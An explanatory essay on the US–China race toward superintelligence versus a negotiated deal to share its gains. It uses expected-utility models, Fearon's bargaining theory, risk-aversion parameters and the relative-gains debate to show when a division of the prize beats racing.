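# How rival powers weigh a winner-take-all AI race against a deal

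## What are the rivals choosing between?

In an AI race, rival powers compete to be the first to build AI systems so capable that their owner could dominate everyone else. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. The alternative is a deal in which the two sides agree in advance how to divide whatever advanced AI brings, so that neither ends up with everything or with almost nothing. Economists and political scientists have long studied choices between a gamble and a sure share, and much of their work on insurance and war also applies to AI.

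The prize in such a race is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead in technology and other respects large enough "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted from the book by Mateusz, a writer at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. A country can be far richer and better armed than its rival and still fall well short of this standard.

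People also use "AI race" for a less extreme contest. The White House's *AI Action Plan* (2025) opened by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, but the rewards it named were setting global standards and gaining economic and security benefits. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI policy, told a conference in September 2025 that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Two countries can split a market 60 to 40 without an agreement. Beall (2025) told a House hearing that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The choice between racing and sharing is this stark only in the race toward superintelligence, the only one that threatens to leave one side with nearly everything.

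### The case for racing

According to Mateusz, two essays did the most to spread the argument for racing in 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was blunter and more detailed.

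Aschenbrenner expects that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and that they would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground campaign. The coalition had 292 deaths, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let the leading country disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them. If AI progress became fast enough, a lead of months might be sufficient.

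Aschenbrenner does not expect China to lose by default. In the decade before he wrote, China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thinks its spies could easily steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He writes that "we risk it all" if America and its allies fail to win, and that defeat might be permanent. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with machines loyal to one person, which would remove the threat of the coups and revolts that have ended past dictatorships.

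He also argues that a lead would improve safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it could stop for six months at a dangerous moment and check that it still controlled its systems. It could not do this with a two-month lead, because it would fear that China was about to overtake it.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a treaty "fanciful". If a few months' lead decides everything, either side could win by starting a secret crash programme, and each would know that the other was tempted. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so that cheating by building some more gained very little. He does want a deal with China eventually, but only once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.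 In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

Officials in Washington have at times come close to this view. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). But less than three weeks later the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Anthropic made a more moderate argument in May 2026, which doesn't depend on anyone dominating the world. It argued that democracies must stay ahead because the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

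Mateusz separates several claims in the case for racing. It may be possible in principle to build an AI that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, it may be good for the United States to build one first, and the United States may even be able to do so soon enough to justify the expense. Someone who accepts all of this can still think racing is a mistake, because the other side will react. It might start its own crash programme, or attack before the American one succeeds. Racing is the right choice only if it beats the alternatives once those reactions are taken into account.

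The evidence that China will race whatever the United States does is thinner than the confidence of the advocates who often make this argument suggests. Mateusz found that in early 2025 the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among many and mostly wanted particular applications of it. He warned that an American crash programme might create the rival it was meant to beat. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a more recent study from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the advocates slightly more support. It concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks) is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, although it does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley. An all-out race could also happen even if both sides are wrong about the prize. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and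 Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and regards a race driven by that expectation as a serious security risk for the United States itself.

Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty because he thinks it would not hold. This is easy to confuse with a different objection, that a gamble on total victory is better than a secure share. If losing would be as terrible as he and Bessent believe, a secure share should be very attractive to anyone who could get one. Economists can say fairly exactly how attractive it should be.

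### What a gamble is worth

Suppose a party has an even chance of ending up with 100 units of resources or 1. The average outcome is 50.5 units. Would the party swap this gamble for a guaranteed 40 units, or even for a guaranteed 15?

Whether a rival should prefer a deal to a race depends on how much extra resources matter to a party that already has plenty. Economists describe this with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the party values it. They calculate a gamble's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The guaranteed amount with the same utility is the gamble's certainty equivalent. A party should accept any guaranteed offer above that amount and refuse any below it.

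Take first a party for which every unit counts the same, so that its utility is simply the number of units it holds. Its expected utility is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5

and its certainty equivalent is 50.5 units as well. Economists call such a party risk-neutral. It looks only at the average.

Now take a party that cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds. Its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, which means that every tenfold increase adds one point: 1 unit has a utility of 0, 10 units a utility of 1, and 100 units a utility of 2. Its expected utility is

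0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

and the sure amount with a utility of 1 is 10 units. So this party would take a guaranteed 11 units over a gamble that pays 50.5 on average. To be rid of the risk it would give up about four-fifths of what the gamble is worth to its risk-neutral counterpart.

This is risk aversion, which means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. The calculation doesn't depend on fear or pessimism. Both parties agree that the odds are even, and they differ only in the shape of their utility curves. The logarithmic party's curve flattens as its resources grow. Starting from 10 units, it gains one point by rising to 100 and loses one point by falling to 1, so it needs a gain of 90 units to offset a loss of 9.

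The result also does not depend on the particular numbers on the utility scale. Doubling every utility would double the expected utility, and the certainty equivalent would still be 10 units. The result would change if the loser got nothing instead of one unit, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A party with logarithmic utility would then accept any sure amount, however small, over the gamble.

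Risk aversion comes in degrees, and a logarithm is only one possible curve. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026), a paper about training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, gives the example of an agent that prefers $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing. That agent is willing to give up at least a fifth of the gamble's $50 average for certainty, which is mild compared with the logarithmic curve. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) uses the logarithmic curve for great powers, with 10,000 units for the winner of the race and 1 for the loser.

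### Why some deal should suit both sides

A certainty equivalent is the least a party should accept in a deal. Whether a deal can meet both parties' minimums is a bargaining problem, and the standard treatment of it comes from the study of war.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war is puzzling because fighting harms both sides, and both know this beforehand. Whatever settlement a war eventually produces, both would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. Even if each government expected to gain more than it lost, one still has to explain what stopped them from finding a settlement that both preferred to war.

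In Fearon's illustration, two people bargain over $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. If they don't, either can start a fight, which costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, which is half of $100 minus the $20 cost. A risk-neutral player will refuse less than that, but any split that gives both more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range.

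Suppose that side A would win a fight with probability *p*, and that fighting would do the two sides harm worth *c*A and *c*B, measured as shares of the prize. If both are risk-neutral, A will accept any share above *p* − *c*A, and B will accept any division that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*B. As long as fighting harms at least one side, there are divisions both would accept. With even odds and harm worth one-fifth of the prize to each side, A's share can lie anywhere between 30% and 70%.

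Fearon adds that risk aversion widens the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting, and that it creates such a range even when fighting costs nothing. The second point matters more for AI, since a race need not involve any fighting. Suppose, as in the earlier gamble, that two parties compete on even terms for 100 units, that the loser gets 1 unit, and that the contest itself destroys nothing. If both are risk-neutral, neither will accept less than 50.5 of the 101 units, so the only possible deal is an even split, which neither prefers to the contest. If both have logarithmic utility, each will accept as little as 10 units, so both prefer any deal that gives each side between 10 and 91. Risk alone is enough to make a deal worthwhile, and any costs of racing would add to the reasons for one.

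Why, then, would rational states ever fail to agree? Fearon names three possible reasons:

- Each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it.
- There is a commitment problem: a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it profitably and cannot bind itself not to.
- The prize cannot be divided.

He found the last of these the least convincing, since states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on another issue. Powell (2006) later argued that supposedly indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the framework to AI and also puts most weight on commitment problems.

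### What the simplest analysis assumes

Forethought's basic comparison of race and deal is deliberately simple. It has two players, although Forethought notes that companies, other states or coalitions could make similar deals. Each player acts as one agent with one set of preferences. Fearon makes the same assumption but grants that it leaves out something very important in practice, which is that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens.

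The players also agree on the odds. If the United States puts its own chance of winning at 60%, China also puts the American chance at 60%. Both assume that without a deal one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they rule out a race with no winner. The prize is fixed and divisible. Racing does not shrink it, and no accident ruins both sides. The assumption about accidents is optimistic, since Aschenbrenner fears a close race because it could lead to one.

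The last and most doubtful assumption is that a deal holds once both sides have signed it. Forethought concedes that great powers have no stronger authority to turn to when one of them cheats, and that a side confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to cheat. Aschenbrenner sees the same problem, but Forethought is more hopeful that the two sides could solve it.

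## What is a chance of total victory worth to a cautious state?

In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, the winner ends up with 10,000 units, a thousand times what it had, and the loser is left with 1, a tenth of what it had. Both countries have the logarithmic utility described earlier.

### The value of the race

Let *p* be the chance that the United States wins, so that China's chance is 1 − *p*. The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The American expected utility is therefore

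*p* × 4 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 4*p*

and the Chinese one is 4(1 − *p*). Since utility here is a base-10 logarithm, the sure amount with a utility of 4*p* is 10 raised to the power 4*p*. The two certainty equivalents are

United States: 10^(4*p*)

China: 10^(4(1 − *p*))

At even odds, each side should value the race at no more than 10², or 100 units, even though it would get about 5,000 units on average. Each should prefer any guaranteed share above 1% of the total, so the American share in a deal could be anything between 1% and 99%.

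The figure is so low because a country with logarithmic utility gets half the value of total victory from the first hundredth of the prize. Going from 1 unit to 100 adds 2 points of utility, and going from 100 to 10,000 adds only 2 more.

If each side needs 100 units to be as well off as in the race, a deal has a surplus of

10,000 − 100 − 100 = 9,800

units. Forethought describes this as the most that the two sides together would pay to secure a deal. Suppose that inspections and other safeguards ate up 97% of everything advanced AI could bring. The two countries could split the remaining 300 units and both would still be better off than if they had raced.

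The 10 units that each country holds today do not enter this calculation, but at even odds a cautious state values the race at ten times that amount. It would race rather than keep its 10 units forever, and would do so whenever its chance of winning was above 25%. In this model, which leaves out accidents, a promise by both sides never to build advanced AI would therefore not be attractive enough to beat the race, so a deal has to share out what the AI brings.

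### When one side is ahead

For any odds, the surplus is

10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

Forethought calculates it for four values of *p*. The minimum demands in the table below come from the same formulas, with the United States as the frontrunner.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning | Frontrunner's minimum | Laggard's minimum | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
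| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

If the two sides are equally likely to win, they can negotiate over almost the whole prize. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning, it should still prefer a guaranteed 4,000 units to a race that would yield 9,000 on average, and the laggard should accept almost anything. Both would still gain from an even split, but the laggard would gain far more. Its utility would rise from 0.4 to 3.7, while the frontrunner's would rise only from 3.6 to 3.7.

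With a 95% chance of total victory, the frontrunner needs at least 63% of the total, which rules out an even split but leaves more than a third of the prize to bargain over. At 99% it needs about 91%, while the laggard needs only about 0.01%. Forethought says that a deal barely exists at these odds and would be overwhelmingly on the frontrunner's terms. But the laggard would still have a lot to bargain for, because its best possible deal would give it nearly 880 units, about 800 times its minimum.

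As the frontrunner's chance of winning rises, the surplus shrinks slowly at first and then very fast. Each extra percentage point in a country's chance of winning raises its minimum demand by about a tenth, which is 10 units when the minimum is 100 but 800 units when it is 8,000. Going from 50% to 60% therefore raises the minimum only from 100 to 251 units. When the frontrunner's chance is 80%, the surplus is still about 8,400 units, so a clear lead does little to reduce the room for a deal, but a near-certain victory removes most of it.

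An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which has a utility of about 3.70. The United States will prefer the split to the race if 4*p* is less than 3.70, so its chance of winning, *p*, must be below about 92%. China will likewise prefer the split if *p* is above about 8%, so both sides prefer it between these limits.

Compared with winning the whole prize, the frontrunner is 0.30 points worse off if it settles for half and 4 points worse off if it loses the race. Settling is therefore worthwhile if it removes a risk of defeat greater than about 7.5% (0.30 ÷ 4).

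### Why some deal always exists

Even when one side has a 99% chance of total victory, some divisions suit both sides. This follows from Jensen's inequality, so it holds for any utility curve that flattens as a state's share grows, not just the logarithm.

A risk-averse state always does better with a guaranteed amount of resources than with a race that would give it the same amount on average. On a graph of the state's utility against its resources, the curve rises but gets flatter. A straight line joins the points on the curve for losing and winning the race. The expected utility of the race is an average of the utilities at those two points, so it lies on the line. The utility of the guarantee lies directly above it on the curve, because the curve bulges upwards between the two points.

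In symbols, let *R* be the uncertain amount of resources a state will end up with, *u* its utility function and E the average over all possible outcomes. If *u* flattens throughout and *R* really is uncertain, then

*u*(E[*R*]) > E[*u*(*R*)]

For a frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning, the expected payoff of the race, E[*R*], is about 9,000 units. A guarantee of that amount has a utility of 3.95, compared with an expected utility of 3.6 for the race.

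Both sides can be guaranteed their averages at once, because the two averages always add up to exactly what the race would leave. At 90% they are 9,000.1 and 1,000.9 units, which add up to the winner's 10,000 plus the loser's 1. (Forethought rounds the total down to 10,000, which affects whether a deal exists only when one side's chance of winning is above about 99.999%.) So the two sides can always divide the total in proportion to their chances of winning. If both are risk-averse, both will prefer this division to the race, but they may not both prefer an even split.

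Economists who study armed conflict reached the same result without AI in mind. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, consider two armed rivals who can either fight, with the winner taking everything, or negotiate. They assume that fighting destroys nothing, so that only attitudes to risk matter. If the total at stake is *F* and one rival would win with probability *p*, its share in a settlement is *pF*, and

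*U*(*pF*) > *pU*(*F*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(0)

for any utility function *U* that flattens throughout. This is true whatever weapons the two have built and whatever odds those weapons give them. The authors add that a division by the odds may not be the best one available, in which case the gain from settling would be even larger.

In the paper's model, the only unknown is who will win, and both rivals know the odds. The paper reports finding no formal work on how risk aversion affects the willingness to settle when there are other unknowns, such as events that neither side foresaw. An AI race would probably have many of these, so the proof applies to a much simpler contest than the real one.

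### A deal as mutual insurance

Forethought compares the deal to mutual insurance, in which people share risk without an insurance company. They pay into a common pot, and anyone who suffers a loss can draw on it. An even split between the United States and China would work in much the same way. Each would give up about 5,000 units if it would otherwise have won, and receive about 5,000 if it would otherwise have lost.

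Even a strong favourite should be interested in a deal. A frontrunner with a 99% chance of winning has a 1% chance of getting 9,999 units less than it hoped for. The average loss is about 100 units, but the frontrunner should be willing to give up as many as 880 to remove the risk. Homeowners make a similar choice when they pay more for fire insurance than the average damage they can expect. The rivals can share the difference between the two amounts, which an insurance company would keep as profit.

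A race is in one way an ideal case for mutual insurance, because each side's loss is the other's gain. In *Mutual Insurance in the Village and Beyond*, Bell, Gersbach and Haller (2024) analyse two households with this relationship. Every year one has a good harvest and the other a bad one, and the total never changes. If the lucky household always gives the right amount to the unlucky one, each can consume its own average harvest every year and neither bears any risk. Two neighbours whose crops fail in the same drought can't insure each other, because neither has anything to give. For the same reason, rival powers couldn't insure each other against a disaster that ruined both.

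The village model has another lesson for the race: the size of the transfers doesn't depend on how much each household dislikes risk. If both are patient and risk-averse enough to take part, each ends up with its average harvest, whether it is mildly or very cautious. A risk-neutral household gains nothing from the arrangement and stays out.

The other, less encouraging lesson is that the village's transfers depend on households needing each other, since no court enforces them. A lucky household gives up part of its harvest because it expects to need help in some later year and knows that the help will stop if it refuses. A country that has just gained a decisive strategic advantage may never need its rival's help again, so it may not have this reason to share.

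### How much depends on the logarithm

If both sides' utility curves flatten throughout, some deal beats the race for both of them, such as dividing the resources in proportion to each side's odds of winning. If the two sides also have the same curve, the surplus is largest at even odds. Each extra point of utility takes more resources than the last, so as the odds move away from even, the frontrunner's minimum demand rises by more than the laggard's falls.

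The size of the surplus is another matter. Forethought has a second, much milder example in which two parties each have an even chance of 100 units or 25, and one gets 100 exactly when the other gets 25. Their utility is the square root of their resources, a curve that flattens more gently than a logarithm. The expected utility of the gamble is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

and its certainty equivalent is 7.5², or 56.25 units. If the parties pool their resources and split them, each gets 62.5. Both are better off, but the surplus is only 12.5 units out of 125, or 10% of the total. In the race at even odds it was 98%.

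Much of this difference comes from the stakes rather than the utility curve. With logarithmic utility, the surplus in the milder example would still be only 20%. The race is so unattractive because the winner gets 10,000 times as much as the loser, a ratio Forethought chose for illustration rather than estimated from evidence about what advanced AI could do.

The loser's single unit matters as much as the winner's 10,000. For a party with logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is the square root of the product of the two outcomes. If the loser of the race kept 100 units instead of 1, each side's minimum demand at even odds would rise from 100 to 1,000. Raising the winner's prize to a million units instead would have the same effect. If the loser kept 100 units, defeat would be less terrible, so the frontrunner would accept an even split only if its chance of winning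 were about 85% or less.

There is a reasonable case for using the logarithm. Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) used it before Forethought did, to argue that the prospect of enormous growth should make rivals less greedy. If total resources were about to grow a thousandfold, a rival would gain far more from getting a substantial share than from raising its share from 50% to 90%. Similarly, in Forethought's example, going from today's 10 units to 5,000 adds 2.70 points of utility, while going from 5,000 to 9,000 adds only 0.26.

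But Drexler also doubts that a logarithm describes people's preferences across such vast differences in wealth. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in yearly income from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. He points out that most people who now live on $100,000 would care much more about the first. A government that felt the same way would accept even less than 100 units in place of a 50% chance of total victory. A government that wanted its last thousand units almost as much as its first would demand thousands of units.

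## How far does the result depend on the assumed attitude to risk?

The logarithm is one setting on a scale. Economists often describe the whole scale with a family of curves in which a single number, *γ* (gamma), measures how strongly a party dislikes risk. If *x* is the party's resources, its utility is

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

Gamma (*γ*) sets how quickly the value of an extra unit of resources falls as a party gains more. When the party's resources double, that value is divided by 2^*γ*. It stays the same if gamma is 0, which makes the party risk-neutral, halves if gamma is 1, and falls to a quarter if gamma is 2. The utility formula is undefined when gamma is exactly 1, so the logarithm replaces it there.

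Economists call this constant relative risk aversion because a party with such a curve, rich or poor, would give up the same percentage of its resources to avoid, say, an even chance of doubling or halving them. No other family of curves has this property, according to EPFL, a Swiss technical university.

### The race with other values of gamma

In the even-odds race, the winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If gamma is 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of resources. The average of the two square roots, 100 and 1, is 50.5, so the certainty equivalent (the sure amount with the same utility as the race) is 50.5², or about 2,550 units. If gamma is 2, utility is −1/*x*, where *x* is resources. The average of 1/10,000 and 1 is just over a half, so the certainty equivalent is just under 2 units.

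| Gamma | Each side's minimum at even odds | Surplus as share of total | Highest chance of winning at which a side accepts an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 5,000 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2,550 | 49% | 70% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 100 | 98% | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Even with gamma at 0.1, about 7% of the prize is left to bargain over. But the minimum demand falls steeply between 0.5 and 1, because the loser's payoff goes from mattering less than the winner's to mattering more, with the logarithm (a gamma of 1) on the border. When gamma is well below 1, the loser's single unit hardly matters, so each side wants a roughly fixed fraction of the prize, which is a quarter if gamma is 0.5. A state with a gamma well above 1 cares little how large the prize is. If its gamma is 2, it would take 2 units for certain over an even chance of 10,000, or even of 10 billion.

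*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replaces the utility curve with one number: how many times better winning is than a cooperative balance of power. The same number can describe the race if losing is worth zero and the alternative to racing is an even split. Winning everything is then twice as good as getting half for a risk-neutral state, but only 1.08 times as good for a state with logarithmic utility. At even odds, a state should race only if the number is above 2.

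### States that like a gamble

A number above 2 is possible. Suppose that a state's utility is the square of its resources, so that each extra unit is worth more than the last. Its expected utility in the race is about 50 million, and a guaranteed 7,071 units would give it the same utility. If both states value resources this way, they need 14,142 units between them, but there are only 10,000, so no division can satisfy both.

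Fearon compares a leader of this kind to a compulsive gambler, since the leader would keep accepting bets until the state was gone. He doubts that many leaders have had such preferences, although he allows that Hitler may have.

A mild taste for risk does not rule out a deal if the contest itself harms both sides. Florida State University's *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes, works through Fearon's model of war with two risk-seeking states. The weaker one has a 40% chance of victory, and war does each side harm equal to a fifth of what victory is worth to it. If utility is the share of the prize raised to the power 1.5, both prefer peace as long as the weaker state gets between about 34% and 46% of the prize. If the power is 2, no division makes both prefer peace.

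Two risk-seeking powers could also agree to draw lots for everything, which would give them the same bet without the expense of racing. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Great powers would find it much harder to make the loser honor the result.

### Why gamma for households does not carry over

Economists estimate gamma from how people save, insure themselves and choose between gambles. Using one of those estimates in a model of the race would give a nearly worthless answer.

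A household that earns $50,000 faces an even chance of going up to $60,000 or down to $40,000. It should accept a guaranteed $49,495 instead if its gamma is 0.5, $48,990 if it is 1 and $48,000 if it is 2. These amounts are within about 3% of each other. With the same three gammas, the race is worth 2,550 units, 100 units and 2 units. An error in gamma that hardly matters for the household could therefore change the value of the race more than a thousandfold.

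The household estimate also assumes that gamma stays constant, and applying it to the race means assuming this across a ten-thousandfold range of resources. Few households choose between outcomes so far apart. Drexler had the same worry about the logarithm.

Fearon points out that an attitude to risk only has meaning relative to some measure, such as money. Suppose a government is risk-neutral about its security, and its security rises with the square root of its resources. It will behave as if its gamma over resources were 0.5. If its security instead rose with the square of its resources, the same government would act as if it liked risk. So choosing a utility curve for a state requires deciding what the state wants resources for.

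### Enough to survive

The calculations so far all assume that each state cares only about the amount it holds and always wants more. If the resources go on health, comfort and public services, it is reasonable to assume that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, made the same assumption about power and used it to explain why states do not spend everything they have on security.

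Many scholars of international relations instead assume that states act above all to preserve their own existence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, describes a model of this kind. In the simplest version, a state cares only about having enough to remain independent. If it needs 1,000 units, its utility is 1 when it has at least that many and 0 when it has fewer. The expected utility of racing is then exactly the state's chance of winning.

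A frontrunner with a 99% chance of winning would accept 1,000 units, because that removes the 1% chance of losing. With logarithmic utility, it would accept no less than 9,120. If both sides have the same threshold, any division that gives each at least 1,000 units is better for both than racing, whatever the odds.

The laggard, however, becomes much harder to satisfy. With a 1% chance of winning, it would accept 1.1 units under logarithmic utility but refuse 999 under the threshold. This is because 999 units would leave it no more independent than 1 would, while racing offers some chance of winning. A weak state could therefore reject a seemingly generous offer and race.

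A deal also requires a total large enough to meet both sides' thresholds. If each side feels safe only with 6,000 units, no division of 10,000 can make both safe. Each then needs to be stronger than the other, so how much a state has compared with its rival now matters, rather than the amount itself.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include this kind of rivalry in a short model of an AI arms race. A country's security is its own AI capability minus *ψ* (psi) times its rival's:

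*U* = own capability − *ψ* × rival's capability

The rivalry coefficient, *ψ*, measures how much a country cares about what its rival has. At 0 it ignores what the rival has, and at 1 it cares only about the gap between them, so each country's utility is exactly the negative of the other's.

In that extreme case, where each side's utility is the negative of the other's, no deal can help both sides. Let *a* be one side's utility from a deal and *r* its expected utility from the race. The other side gets −*a* from the deal and −*r* from the race. The first side prefers the deal only if *a* is greater than *r*, and the second only if *a* is less than *r*. This is true whatever the shape of either side's utility curve, so it holds for any degree of risk aversion.

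Destruction doesn't favour a deal either. If racing destroyed half the prize, the winner would be about 5,000 units ahead and the loser 5,000 behind. At even odds, each side's average gap would be zero, the same as under an even split. With *ψ* at 0.5, by contrast, the destructive race would be worth about 1,250 to each side and an even split 2,500.

A deal is impossible only if the two states have opposed preferences about the risk as well as about who gets each unit. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students, argues that all gains are relative whenever states divide a fixed good, since a better share for one is a worse share for the other. That is true of the 10,000 units, but two states with logarithmic utility both prefer a split to the race because they both dislike the risk.

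Suppose that each state has the logarithmic utility used earlier but subtracts *ψ* times its rival's. At even odds its minimum demand changes as follows:

| Rivalry coefficient | Each side's minimum | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 951 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 3,990 | 20% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0% |

Rivalry can be quite intense before it does much damage to the prospects for a deal. A state that minds its rival's success half as much as it values its own still has four-fifths of the prize to negotiate over. Most of the loss comes as *ψ* gets close to 1.

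### How much do states mind a rival's gains?

Political scientists argued about this for years without AI in mind. An absolute gain is the direct benefit a state gets from cooperating. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) explains that a relative gain is the amount by which a state's benefit exceeds its partner's, so neither state makes one if both benefit equally. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states will turn down even large absolute gains if their partners stand to gain more, because with no world government to protect them, they have to fear what a stronger partner might do later.

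Grieco wrote a state's utility as its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds it, where *k* measures sensitivity to the gap. Lieshout showed that this formula is more favourable to cooperation than Grieco intended. If a state gets 25 units, its partner gets 60 and *k* is 0.7, the state's utility is

25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5

This is above zero, so the state should cooperate even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Grieco's formula can be rewritten in the form Catalini and colleagues use, with *ψ* equal to *k*/(1 + *k*). Because *ψ* is then below 1 however large *k* is, even Grieco's anxious states never reach the point where a deal is impossible in principle.

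Lieshout's second objection was that Grieco did not ask what would happen to a state that refused a deal. A state may hate to see an ally gain far more than it does, but it will still join the alliance if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. A laggard in the AI race is in a similar position, so it should compare an unequal deal with probable defeat rather than with equality.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the problem, and Snidal responded with a further proof that his result did not depend on them. Both appear in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Snidal's finding gives little reason for optimism about AI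 while the race has only two serious contestants, because he agreed that concern for relative gains does the most harm in that case.

Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) is more useful to a would-be negotiator. It attributes the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face rather than to a basic preference for being ahead. On this view, a government worries about its rival's gains when the rival could use them to attack. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats AI rivalry similarly. Its measure of the winner's advantage includes both hostility between the two sides and how quickly a win would turn into military superiority.

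If Powell is right, *ψ* depends partly on the deal itself. An agreement that left each side able to defend itself would lower *ψ*, because each would have less to fear from the other's wealth. An agreement that divided resources but ignored weapons would leave *ψ* high. Me-or-them rivalry would then be a weaker objection to deals in general than to badly designed ones, though a good deal would depend heavily on enforcement.

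### Aims that grow with resources

A state may also want more than a comfortable share for reasons other than fear. A government that wants to spread its ideology may find that ten times the resources spread it ten times as far. The same could be true of a moral aim, such as creating as many flourishing lives as possible. Forethought notes that impartial values may scale more linearly with resources than private ones do. A state with such aims has a gamma close to 0. It would demand about half the prize at even odds, and 9,000 units instead of 3,981 with a 90% chance of winning.

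The problem is worse if each side thinks the other's ideology does harm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) separates the claim that a state should race out of self-interest from the claim that it should race because its victory would be much better for the world. Someone who believes the second claim strongly enough will count the rival's share as a loss, which adds rivalry to a linear utility curve. If both governments think this way and each considers the other's rule as bad as its own is good, no deal is possible, as in the earlier case.

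Few governments have only one aim, and their ordinary aims can greatly reduce the minimum they would accept in a deal. Suppose a state gets half the value of total victory from logarithmic utility and half from an aim that grows in proportion to resources. At even odds, its minimum demand is about 1,840 units, compared with 100 if it had only logarithmic utility and 5,000 if it had only the proportional aim. Two such states would still have a surplus of 63% of the prize to divide.

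Forethought also gives a moral reason for sharing. People who are unsure which values are right should probably prefer a future with several value systems to betting everything on one, partly because people with different values can trade with each other. This argument will not persuade a government that has no doubts about its ideology.

### Trade between cautious and bold

A risk-neutral or even risk-seeking state can still gain from a deal if its rival is cautious. Suppose the United States is risk-neutral, China has logarithmic utility, and each is equally likely to win the race. The United States would need about 5,000 units to accept a deal and China would need 100, leaving nearly 4,900 to divide. If the United States were risk-seeking enough to demand 7,071, more than 2,800 would still be left. At these odds, only one side has to be cautious for a deal to benefit both. In effect, the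 other side insures it against losing the race, and in return it accepts a guaranteed share of less than half.

Forethought gives an example in which the size of the prize is uncertain too. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has logarithmic utility. Each will get 100 units if the total is large and 10 if it is small, and the two outcomes are equally likely. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is large and that she will give him 8 if it is small. Annie then gets 130 or 2, which raises her average from 55 to 66. Bob gets 70 or 18, which raises his certainty equivalent from 31.6 to 35.5. Rival powers with different attitudes to risk could divide the proceeds of AI in the same way, with the less risk-averse one taking a larger share if the proceeds are large.

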